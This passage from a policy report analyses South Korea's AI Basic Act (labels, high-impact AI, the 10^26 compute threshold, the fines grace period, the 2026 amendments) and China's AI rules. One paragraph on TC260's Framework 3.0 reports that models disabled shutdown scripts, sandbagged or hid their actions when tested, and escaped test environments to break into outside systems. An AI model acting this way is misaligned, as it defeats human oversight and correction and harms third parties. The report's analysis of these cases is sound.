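The bills behind the Act predated the political crisis during which parliament passed it. A parliamentary subcommittee merged them into one text in November 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. On 3 December President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Parliament voted it down within hours, impeached Yoon on 14 December and passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December. An acting president promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

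Parliament passed the act before the United States turned to deregulation, but Trump had already won the American election seven weeks earlier after promising to repeal Biden's AI order. The MLex article *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one* describes the legislative process as rushed and partly inspired by the EU's AI Act.

In June 2025 South Koreans elected Lee Jae Myung of the Democratic Party to replace Yoon. His election did not threaten the law, because his party already held the majority in the parliament that had passed it, but pressure from businesses did. They had been asking for more time since early that year, and at least one lawmaker proposed postponing the Act until January 2029, as Lee reports in her overview of the law.

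The businesses had a good case, because the government was late in publishing the draft enforcement decree, which sets out the Act's thresholds and procedures. The ministry had promised a draft by the end of June 2025 but published it on 8 September. It began a 40-day consultation on a revised version on 12 November, leaving about a month between the end of the consultation and the day the Act took effect.

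The Act still took effect on time, probably because the ministry offered a grace period that gave companies relief from fines without requiring parliament to amend the law. A full postponement would also have delayed support that businesses wanted, since most of the Act promotes the industry by supporting research, data centres, training and exports. Public worry about AI gave politicians another reason to keep it. In 2024 Telegram users had used AI to make sexual images, mostly of underage girls, and fabricated pictures of Lee Jae Myung circulated before the 2025 election. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy, told reporters that the law was imperfect and that "it passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going".

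There is less evidence of American trade pressure over the Act than over the EU's rules. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, South Korea promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. Its examples were network usage fees and rules for online platforms. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US Commerce Department guide for exporters, does not criticize the law. It describes the Korean system as flexible, contrasts it with the "more prescriptive EU model" and explains how American companies can comply.

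American critics objected to the Act. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, praises its industrial strategy but says its regulation falls "dangerously short". The paper criticises broad definitions, blunt labelling duties and compute thresholds, and reporting that checks procedures instead of performance. But the US government had little reason to use its bargaining power against a law with a tiny maximum fine. The Act's survival is therefore weaker evidence of resistance to American pressure than the survival of the EU's rules for AI models.

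### Labels for generated content

The Act affects ordinary companies mostly through its rules on generative AI. A company must tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI and must label what the product makes. It can mark most output invisibly in the file's metadata, but it must put a clear notice on images, audio or video that people could mistake for real. ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a deepfake video must show a logo throughout the clip and that the rules are lighter for creative works.

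The ministry's guidance also distinguishes content that stays inside a service from content that users can download or share. A chatbot or game can use an on-screen notice, while an exported video needs a clearer label. People who use generative AI privately or for non-commercial purposes do not have to label their content.

These duties are binding, but they are not safety rules in the sense used here. They still get much of the attention paid to the law. Of the 461 online enquiries the ministry's help desk had received by September 2026, 212 were about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*).

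### High-impact AI

The second set of duties concerns high-impact AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in areas the Act lists. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives ten:

- energy supply
- drinking water production
- healthcare services
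- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests
- judgements that greatly affect a person's rights, such as hiring and loan decisions
- transport
- government decisions that affect the public
- the assessment of schoolchildren

The government can add more entries by decree. Which entry applies depends on what a company uses the AI for, so a car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI falls under the hiring entry.

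A company must check before launch whether its system is high-impact. A lawyer's column in inews24, 정 (2026), *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, explains that the system must fall in a listed area and pose a serious risk. The seriousness of the risk depends on how many people the system affects, how often it could go wrong, what would follow and how far a human really controls the result. Software that corrects spelling in applications would not count, but software that scores and ranks the applicants might. This holds even if a manager signs off each decision, because a manager who simply copies the ranking does not really control the result. A company that can't tell whether its system is high-impact may ask the ministry, but only after making its own assessment.

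Operators of high-impact AI must manage its risks, be able to explain its results, protect users, keep a human in charge and document all of this. Cooley notes that they need only "make efforts" to assess its effect on basic rights. These safety rules have a similar purpose to the EU's postponed duties on high-risk systems, and took effect almost two years before the EU's new date of December 2027.

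In practice, the duties may cover very little. In January 2026 the government described high-impact AI as fully automated systems and said that no service in South Korea qualified, though highly autonomous cars might in future. That reading is much narrower than the one in the column, where a manager's signature does not by itself exempt a system. Companies that followed the government's description could reasonably conclude that the duties did not apply to them.

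### The duty on high-performance AI

Article 32 of the Act is aimed at frontier developers. It applies to high-performance AI systems above a compute threshold that the government sets by decree. Operators must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, maintain a risk-management process that monitors the system and responds to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry.

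Article 32 is more demanding than Biden's reporting order because it requires developers to mitigate risks. It resembles the EU's Article 55 in outline but is less specific. It does not mention red-team tests or the theft of model weights, though the ministry could add them in a notice, a binding document that sets out how to comply. The ministry published a draft notice in July 2026. According to the Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026), it had still not issued the final version on 29 October, so developers did not know exactly what would satisfy the duty nine months after it took effect. They had only non-binding guidelines, while the EU's developers had a detailed Code.

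A system counts as high-performance only if it meets three criteria together, which 윤 (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, lists:

- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations
- it uses state-of-the-art technology
- it could pose a grave risk to basic rights

Accounts of the drafts suggest that the rule was originally wider. Cooley mentions only the compute figure, while Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* says systems could also qualify by designation as frontier or high-risk. Both are summaries and may simplify, but if they are accurate, the government narrowed its main frontier safety rule while writing the details, months after Vance's speech in Paris. That would be a small piece of evidence for the dilution view, although nothing shows that Washington asked for the change.

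#### What falls between the two thresholds

South Korea's threshold is the same as Biden's and ten times the EU's 10^25. The gap is wide enough for very large models to fit inside it, as a calculation with the usual approximation shows:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token (2 × 10^11) and that a developer trains on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10^13). Its training compute is

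6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations.

The model's training compute is almost five times the EU's threshold and just under half of South Korea's. To reach South Korea's threshold of 10^26 without enlarging the model, the developer would need about 83 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as in this training run. The table compares this model with a larger training run and with the DeepSeek model of December 2024.

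| Model | Training compute (operations) | EU duties on systemic risk | South Korean duties on high-performance AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's model of December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Only if the Commission designates it | No |
| The example model | 4.8 × 10^25 | Yes, unless the provider shows that it poses no systemic risk | No |
| The example model with 90 trillion tokens | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes, with the same exception | Only if it meets the other two criteria |

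Article 32 does not apply to a model below the threshold, however capable it is. Unlike the Commission, the South Korean ministry cannot designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous.

The Korean decree's threshold of 10^26 operations counts all the operations used in training. Some descriptions, including those by Lee and ZwillGen, give it in operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed. No computer comes near that rate.

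#### Which models the duty reaches

In January 2026 the government said that no model was subject to the Act's safety duties. That may no longer be true, because developers have since released many more capable models, but greater capability does not always require more compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.

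A company can therefore lead the field with a model to which Article 32 does not apply. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" Claude models, so one or more may exceed the threshold, and other developers may train with more compute than Anthropic. At best, the Korean duty applies to a few of the largest models and misses others that are about as capable. If developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation, a fixed threshold will miss more such models.

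Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high. The ministry can't rely on such estimates to decide who is covered, and would have to get the figures from the companies. During the grace period, it has largely given up the investigations it could use to check those figures.

The third criterion, whether a model endangers basic rights, may be the hardest to apply. A developer can count operations, but it would have to argue about the risk to rights. The main fears about frontier AI, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, are not usually described as threats to basic rights. A broad reading could cover them, because an attack that kills people violates their most basic right, but a company that wanted to avoid the duty would argue for a narrower reading.

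### Foreign companies and their representatives

The Act applies to AI from abroad if it affects the Korean market or Korean users. This matters for Article 32, because the companies most likely to pass 10^26 operations are foreign. A foreign AI company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
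- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the previous year

The requirement to appoint a domestic representative may also apply to a company that the ministry has fined for ignoring an order. The representative answers the ministry's questions and is legally responsible for safety reports. This gives officials somebody in the country to hold to account when a developer serves Koreans only over the internet, but it doesn't make the developer's head office easier to inspect.

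### Fines, orders and the grace period

The largest fine under the Act is 30 million won, about $20,000. According to Cooley, a company can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. Cooley does not list poor risk management under Article 32, so the ministry would have to find the failure and order the company to correct it, and could fine the company only if it disobeyed. The EU can fine a large developer tens of thousands of times as much.

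No frontier developer would change its plans to avoid a $20,000 fine. The ministry's power to suspend a service that threatens safety matters more, because losing access to Korean customers could cost a company far more than the fine. That power also makes the safety duties binding under this report's definition.

During the grace period, the ministry generally defers both fines and fact-finding investigations, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. Officials said at the start that they might extend the period, depending on international standards and market conditions.

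The inews24 column stresses that the government has deferred the penalties but left the duties in force. A company that does nothing to meet them is still breaking the law. But the exceptions suit a law on ordinary products better than one on catastrophic risk. Enforcing a duty to prevent disasters is most useful before any harm occurs, when an inspector might find that a developer has skipped a test. Under the exceptions, the ministry would generally have to wait until someone had been hurt.

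Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has called South Korea's first year of guidance before penalties a useful reference for other countries, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. AWS has to comply with many such laws, so its praise mostly shows that the Korean approach suits large companies.

### Objections from industry and civil society

The best-known sign of trouble for the Act is a December 2025 Startup Alliance survey in which 98% of 101 Korean AI startups said they were not ready to comply. But the decree was still a draft when they answered, so they could hardly have prepared for its final requirements. The survey is also little evidence about frontier safety, because such startups do not train models with 10^26 operations. It does show why the politics of the Act center on small companies, labels and high-impact AI. The Act applies the same duties to a startup as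 to a large company with its own legal department.

Larger businesses have asked for narrower rules. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries sent the ministry 19 proposals, according to the Busan Ilbo. The federation wanted to separate AI that a company uses only for its own work from commercial services, unless the AI is high-impact. It also asked for a narrower definition of generative AI, because the present one might cover software that only predicts a score or a probability. Some of the proposals would shift responsibility from one company to another. For example, if one company builds a general office tool and another turns it into a high-impact service, the federation thinks the second company should manage the new risks.

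The treatment of in-house AI also worries people on the other side. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a bank that builds its own AI to assess loans. The bank could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI, and therefore has no duties under the Act, including any duty to tell applicants about the AI. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that Kang did not endorse this reading and wanted the law to rule it out. Applicants who do not know that a machine scored their application have little chance of challenging the result. The federation's proposal would not protect the bank, because loan assessment is on the high-impact list, but both sides want clearer definitions.

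Civil society groups say the Act does too little for people harmed by AI. Lee reports that they complained of weak thresholds and missing consequences, and that the national human rights commission warned that the unclear decree would leave loopholes. Human rights lawyers pointed to Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. The Act would only have required a label on the images, with a fine for leaving it off. A separate South Korean criminal law punishes people who make sexual deepfakes to distribute them, with up to five years in prison. The EU, by contrast, responded to Grok by banning companies from selling systems without reasonable safeguards.

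Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service raised a newer problem at the same seminar. An AI agent can take many steps in a short time, which makes it hard to tell which step went wrong and whether the developer or the operator was at fault. Jeong said the Act did not adequately address liability or compensation. He wanted companies to keep records that investigators could use to reconstruct an accident, but also wanted parliament to study the economic and social effects of any new rule before adopting it.

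### The amendments of 2026

Lawmakers began trying to change the Act within months of its start. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026 they introduced nine amendment bills, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The bills pull in different directions:

| Main sponsor | What the bill would do | Effect on safety duties |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Sung-won (People Power Party) | Let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety | Adds |
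| Kim Hyun (Democratic Party) | Make companies set limits on what AI agents may do and manage the risks of connecting them to other systems | Adds |
| Chae Hyun-il (Democratic Party) | Require security reviews and access controls when public bodies use AI | Adds, for public bodies |
| Jeon Jong-deok (Progressive Party) | Count AI that assigns or manages workers as high-impact | Widens |
| Kim Woo-young (Democratic Party) | Drop the label where AI only helps with simple editing | None, since it concerns labels |

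Of the nine bills, Kim Sung-won's matters most for frontier developers. It would cover models designated as dangerous, which could fill the gap left by the compute threshold. His office argued that the current law has no adequate system for managing high-risk models or the cyber threats they pose. Kim belongs to the conservative opposition, so support for tighter frontier rules extends beyond the president's party. On 7 August, however, seven of the bills were waiting in committee and the other two were still open for public comment.

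The amendments that passed concerned other matters. One, in force since 21 July, requires public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and supports people who have difficulty using AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). Another, passed in October, requires publicly funded projects to share their training data, according to 뉴스핌's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026). By autumn 2026 parliament had amended the Act at least twice but had not changed its safety duties, either by repealing them under pressure from business or by strengthening them after that summer's AI incidents.

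On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates policy across ministries, adopted principles for future AI legislation. Under these principles, ministries should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, and clarify companies' present duties before adding to them. According to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, the committee was reacting to the large number of proposed AI laws. Members of the current parliament had introduced 477 bills that mention AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years.

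The committee allowed exceptions. It wants to consider separate laws for defence and national security because the Basic Act does not cover them. It also promised quick legislation if misuse of AI became a real danger to people's lives or rights that existing laws could not deal with. A new task force on superintelligence has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan. These decisions leave room for stricter frontier rules, probably as amendments to the Basic Act, but do not create any.

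Ministers' other statements suggest that they put growth first. In September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected calls to slow AI development. He argued that a country trying to catch up cannot adjust its pace as a leading country can, though he also wanted effective safeguards, according to 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*. The 2027 budget also favors growth, with more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion won, less than 0.5 percent as much, for safety and trust. 이데일리's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026) reports that in October a lawmaker from the president's party asked whether the government was only accelerating AI development. The science ministry said it would publish a safety plan in December.

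The ministry must also decide whether to start enforcing the Act. In December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend the grace period beyond January, arguing that fines would cause confusion while the detailed standards were unfinished, according to 전자신문's *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”* (2026). The ministry set the timetable for those standards, so its own delays are now the best argument against enforcing the law. An extension would fit the delay view, but it would be due more to Korean employers than to Washington. If the ministry let the grace period end, it could investigate frontier developers, but it would first have to identify a developer whose model met all three criteria.

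## China's binding AI rules and how far they concern safety

China began regulating public chatbots in August 2023, before the EU or South Korea passed its AI law, but it still has no general AI law. Ministries and regulators have instead written separate rules for particular kinds of AI service. These rules are binding and authorities enforce them, but they mostly concern what a service tells or shows the public. The Chinese documents that deal in detail with loss of control and AI-driven cyberattacks are voluntary.

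### Which documents bind companies

Chinese AI documents with very different legal force often have similar titles. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk for the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI, Ng sorts them into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The National People's Congress (China's parliament) and its Standing Committee pass laws. Ministries and agencies issue their own rules, usually called "measures", which also bind companies but rank below laws and can carry only limited fines. Technical committees write standards and frameworks, most of which companies may legally ignore.

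| Document | Date | Does it bind companies? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | In force August 2023 | Yes | Testing, filing and content of public AI services |
| Labelling measures | In force September 2025 | Yes | Marks on AI-generated content |
| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | No, it addresses the state | Support for AI research and better oversight |
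| Ethics review measures | Issued April 2026 | Yes | Review of research projects before they start |
| Measures on humanlike AI services | In force July 2026 | Yes | AI companions, especially for children |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | 2024, revised 2025 and 2026 | No | Risks of every kind, including loss of control |

### How a chatbot gets its filing number

The generative AI measures apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The test for such services comes from older rules for online platforms, and regulators apply it broadly enough to include most public chatbots.

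The procedure has four main steps:

1. The company assesses its own service or hires someone to do it. The assessor checks the training data, a sample of the model's answers, and safeguards such as lists of blocked keywords.
2. The company sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions, its keyword list and the instructions it gave to the people who labelled its training data.
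3. Provincial officials study the application and put their own questions to the model. They can send the application back for changes.
4. The national CAC makes the final decision. If it accepts the service, it issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list.

A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model usually needs only a shorter local registration.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set out the details of the assessment in a 2024 technical document. It lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also decline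 at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. But it may decline no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

These pass marks suit ordinary content better than catastrophic risks, because they measure average behaviour, and even one answer that helps someone make a biological weapon may be too many. Suppose a company has 2,000 questions, and 50 of them, the minimum for that risk, are about promoting terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of the terrorism questions. A model that answered all 25 badly and everything else well would score 97.5% and pass, although officials who ask their own questions might notice the problem.

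This procedure, which Chinese law calls a filing, works much like a licence because a company required to file can't lawfully launch its service until the CAC accepts it. The public lists include only accepted services, so outsiders can't tell how many applications officials reject or why. Regulators can also order changes to a service that breaks the measures, suspend it, or have a foreign service blocked. The CAC still accepts many services. According to Yicai headlines, Shanghai alone had at least 38 new filings between June and September 2026, including Apple's AI features.

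### Labels and penalties

Under the labelling measures, a company must put a visible or audible notice on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and a mark in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the mark and warn users about content that appears to come from AI. The regulator had proposed duties for platforms in its 2024 draft, according to issue 17 of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Users can ask for a copy without the visible notice, but the company must then keep a record of the request for at least six months, which the authorities can use to find out who made a video without the notice.

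The measures set no fines of their own and leave penalties to existing laws. So far, regulators have mostly enforced them by ordering corrections to apps, having apps removed from app stores and acting against individual accounts. In February 2026 the CAC announced penalties against thousands of accounts that had posted AI-generated material without a label. These penalties fell largely on people who post content and gave model developers no reason to test for dangerous abilities.

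### The rules on AI companions

The CAC and four other agencies issued the final measures on humanlike AI services on 10 April 2026, after a draft in December 2025. They cover services that offer continuous emotional interaction, such as AI friends and partners, but not tutoring bots or office assistants. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors, and need a parent's consent before serving children under 14. If a user is in serious danger, such as when considering suicide, the company must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

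The duty to intervene makes this a safety rule, and the agencies adopted it more than a year after Trump revoked Biden's order. But it concerns the psychological effects of chatbots, and American companies face pressure over those too. OpenAI and Character.AI face lawsuits in the United States over users' emotional dependence and suicides, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

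Several companies withdrew features before the measures took effect on 15 July. Tencent removed custom characters from its Yuanbao assistant in June. On 3 July, ByteDance told users of Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, that its version of the feature would close on the 15th, and Alibaba made a similar announcement for Qwen the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). Users had built assistants, tutors and companions with fixed personalities, and some protested at losing their chat histories.

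Some headlines called these features "AI agents", which made the withdrawals look more important for frontier safety than they were. The companies removed role-playing characters, not the agents that shop, make bookings or automate work (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots*, 2026). Doubao's notice also directed users to a separate companion app, so ByteDance stayed in the companion business. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes an analyst who thinks the companies also wanted to spend less on features that made little money. The approaching deadline still best explains why three competitors acted within weeks of each other. The measures didn't prohibit companions for adults, so the companies removed more than they had to, perhaps because user-designed characters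 are hard to check.

Industry had already won some concessions. The December draft covered humanlike AI in general and required a human to take over the conversation in an emergency. In the final version, the agencies narrowed the scope and replaced the human takeover with a looser duty to take "necessary intervention measures", but they made the rules for children stricter. Chinese regulators, like European ones, weaken draft rules when companies persuade them that the rules would be too hard to follow.

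### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The most prominent AI provision passed by China's parliament is Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law. The parliament's Standing Committee added it on 28 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the article, the state will support AI research, data and computing power; improve ethical guidelines; strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight; and promote the use of AI in cybersecurity.

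Concordia AI argues in issue 23 of AI Safety in China that the article creates no new binding duty for developers. It points out that the article is in the chapter on how the state will support and promote cybersecurity, and that each clause describes a task for the government. The article also doesn't address specific dangers such as the use of AI in cyberattacks.

Chinese legal scholars sometimes describe the article more favourably. In an interview with Legal Daily, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences says that it provides a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. Zhi and Concordia AI can both be right, because regulators could cite Article 20 as their authority for a later rule on dangerous models, but until they write one, the article gives companies no new duties. The same revision raised fines for some existing cybersecurity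 offences, and these apply to AI companies as to any other network operator.

### What reaches loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework gives these dangers the most attention. The first version, published in 2024, warned that AI could make biological and chemical weapons easier to build and that people might lose control of advanced systems. The 2025 version added a warning that open-source models help criminals train malicious ones. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the proposed remedy unsatisfying because TC260 only recommended better assessment of how security flaws spread from such models. TC260 prepared version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance and published it on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

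TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific than the previous version. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that the speed and direction of its progress may exceed what people can foresee and control. It describes three kinds of incident from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models also escaped from a test environment and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. This closely matches OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, though TC260 doesn't name a company. The framework also warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack a computer system, and that defences based on fixed rules may fail.

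The legal scholar Wen Yuheng says that the framework isn't a mandatory law but that regulators can measure companies against it. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces the broadcast interview in which he says this. A company that wants regulators to accept its next chatbot has a reason to follow guidance that the CAC helped shape. But that pressure is strongest for services offered to the public in China, and a developer that finds the guidance too costly to follow can ignore it without breaking a law.

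Official testing has moved in the same direction, with some delay. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to issue 24 of AI Safety in China. In February 2026, it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, according to issue 26. CAICT's first results of 2026 were for agents that run on phones and other devices, and many of these agents did not reliably refuse malicious tasks.

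Among the binding rules, the ethics review measures come closest to addressing frontier safety. The industry ministry and nine other institutions issued them on 2 April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before they begin, and some high-risk projects need another review by outside experts. China's general rules on research ethics, from 2023, already required a second review of highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health. The draft of the new measures required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version has no such exception.

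These measures apply to research and development, which the EU's AI Act largely exempts until a developer puts its model on the market. In principle, a Chinese committee could therefore stop a dangerous training run that the European Commission could not. But the committee may consist of the company's own staff, and the measures lack the EU's detailed list of dangerous capabilities to test for. Two state institutes plan to write standards on how to assess ethical risks and review projects. If those standards require tests for hacking or biological misuse, the measures could become a serious safety rule for frontier AI. Otherwise, a committee could approve most projects after checking only privacy and bias.

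TC260's September 2025 guide to AI emergencies has similar limits. It sorts incidents into four levels of severity and tells companies to prepare response teams, contain the damage and notify regulators. Concordia AI notes in its newsletter that the guide mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and does not mention loss of control or other dangerous misuse. Concordia AI belongs to TC260's AI safety working group, so it is well informed about the committee but not independent of it.

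| Danger | Voluntary guidance and tests | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Framework 3.0 describes it at length, and CAICT's benchmark includes it | Ethics review could cover it, but nothing sets a test |
| Cyberattacks by AI | Framework 3.0 and, briefly, the emergency guide | General cybersecurity and criminal law, with no duty to test a model's hacking ability |
| Biological misuse | The framework has warned of it since 2024 | Ethics review could cover it, and the filing tests don't measure the ability |

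None of China's binding rules applies specifically to the most capable models, whether defined by compute or by ability, so the Chinese developers that stayed out of the EU's Code of Practice have no comparable duty at home. The rules also focus on companies that provide a service and exempt research and the open release of models, according to Concordia AI's summary of an article in *Science* by leading Chinese legal scholars and industry experts. A developer that files its chatbot with the CAC can also publish the model's weights for anyone to download and modify. The article, co-written by a DeepSeek employee, recommends "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of extreme risks from misuse.

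Officials and companies became more concerned about such risks in 2026. AI Safety in China reported in September that the AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to the risks of combining AI with biology. It also covered a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and, in October, limits on using Moonshot's Kimi for offensive hacking. The binding rules described here required neither the staged release nor the limits, which resemble American developers' voluntary precautions more than compliance with a law.

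### Whether content control counts as safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it when discussing banned speech, stolen data and dangerous models. A long list of Chinese "AI safety" rules can therefore include few that address serious physical harm.

Content control can reasonably be counted as partly about safety. A chatbot needs similar training and filters to refuse questions about making explosives and questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. TC260's emergency guide classes an AI system that shares hacking techniques as a content problem. The CAC could also use the filing system to test whether each new chatbot would help with biological weapons, without a new law.

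But the authorities have mostly used this system to control political speech. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* cites tests in which leading Chinese models refused or evaded questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and President Xi Jinping, or repeated the government's position. CAICT's safety work also covers political content. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, in a joint test with the company Ant Group, found that 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories and called this a new type of "content security risk". Such work leaves engineers less time to address dangerous capabilities.

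Content tests also miss the dangers that concern frontier researchers most. An agent may break into a server without ever writing a forbidden sentence. A model can refuse every dangerous question in a test and still have the knowledge to answer, so someone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away and get the answers. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users can remove or weaken the safeguards of open models and that developers can't repair every copy afterwards.

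Rules that only suppress political speech should therefore not count as safety rules, even when Chinese officials call them that. The filing system also screens for content that promotes terrorism or violence, so it counts as a weak safety rule.

### What became of the comprehensive AI law

The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Based on the 2025 plans, the government no longer seemed in a hurry, according to issue 21 of AI Safety in China. On 11 May 2026, the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The parliament's Standing Committee published a more cautious plan the same day. The committee told the relevant bodies to research and draft such legislation and said it would schedule a review depending on circumstances.

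Officials have repeated the promise since then. In July, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, called for faster work on an AI law, according to Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委* (2026). But the bills for the Standing Committee's next session, listed in People's Daily's *全国人大常委会法工委通报拟审议的法律草案情况* (2026), did not include one. They dealt with subjects such as medical insurance, farmland and bankruptcy. On 3 November, another official at the agency said that China would accelerate "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation. *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (覃, 2026), which reported the statement for the business outlet Caixin, noted that China still had no national law specifically on AI.

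One reason for the delay is disagreement over whether to pass a single law. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. Zhi prefers to keep separate rules until regulators better understand the technology, its uses and their own experience, and then pass a unified law. He also wants to move the filing and security assessment from agency rules into a higher-ranking law within three to five years, which would give them more authority. His first priority, though, is to make it easier for companies to obtain data, algorithms and computing power.

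Groups of legal scholars have published their own draft AI laws, some of which would go further on frontier risk than any current rule. The group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes that developers of foundation models monitor and assess risks throughout a model's life and take technical measures against catastrophes from loss of control, and it would extend these duties to agents. A 13-page draft from Nanjing University would prohibit some uses, set duties for high-risk activities and leave most of the details to later regulations. These proposals show what Chinese experts are worried about, but developers do not have to follow them, and the government has not said which approach it prefers.

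### What a regulated competitor shows

China's government made companies test and file their chatbots, label their output and redesign popular products while they were trying to catch up with American rivals, and Chinese companies still produce the best open models. This record weakens the argument, often made by opponents of AI regulation in the United States, that strict rules would let China win. Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, explains Beijing's approach by saying that it sees a decade-long contest over whose technology developing countries use, who sets international rules and whose industries benefit most from AI. A government with that view can accept delaying a product by a few months.

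The evidence is weaker for frontier safety. Chinese rules are strictest for services with large audiences and much lighter for training and open release, where much of the technical competition takes place. The *Science* article presents those exemptions as a way to encourage innovation. China has therefore shown that a major power can compete while regulating its chatbots, but not that it would accept a serious delay to its most capable models for the sake of safety.

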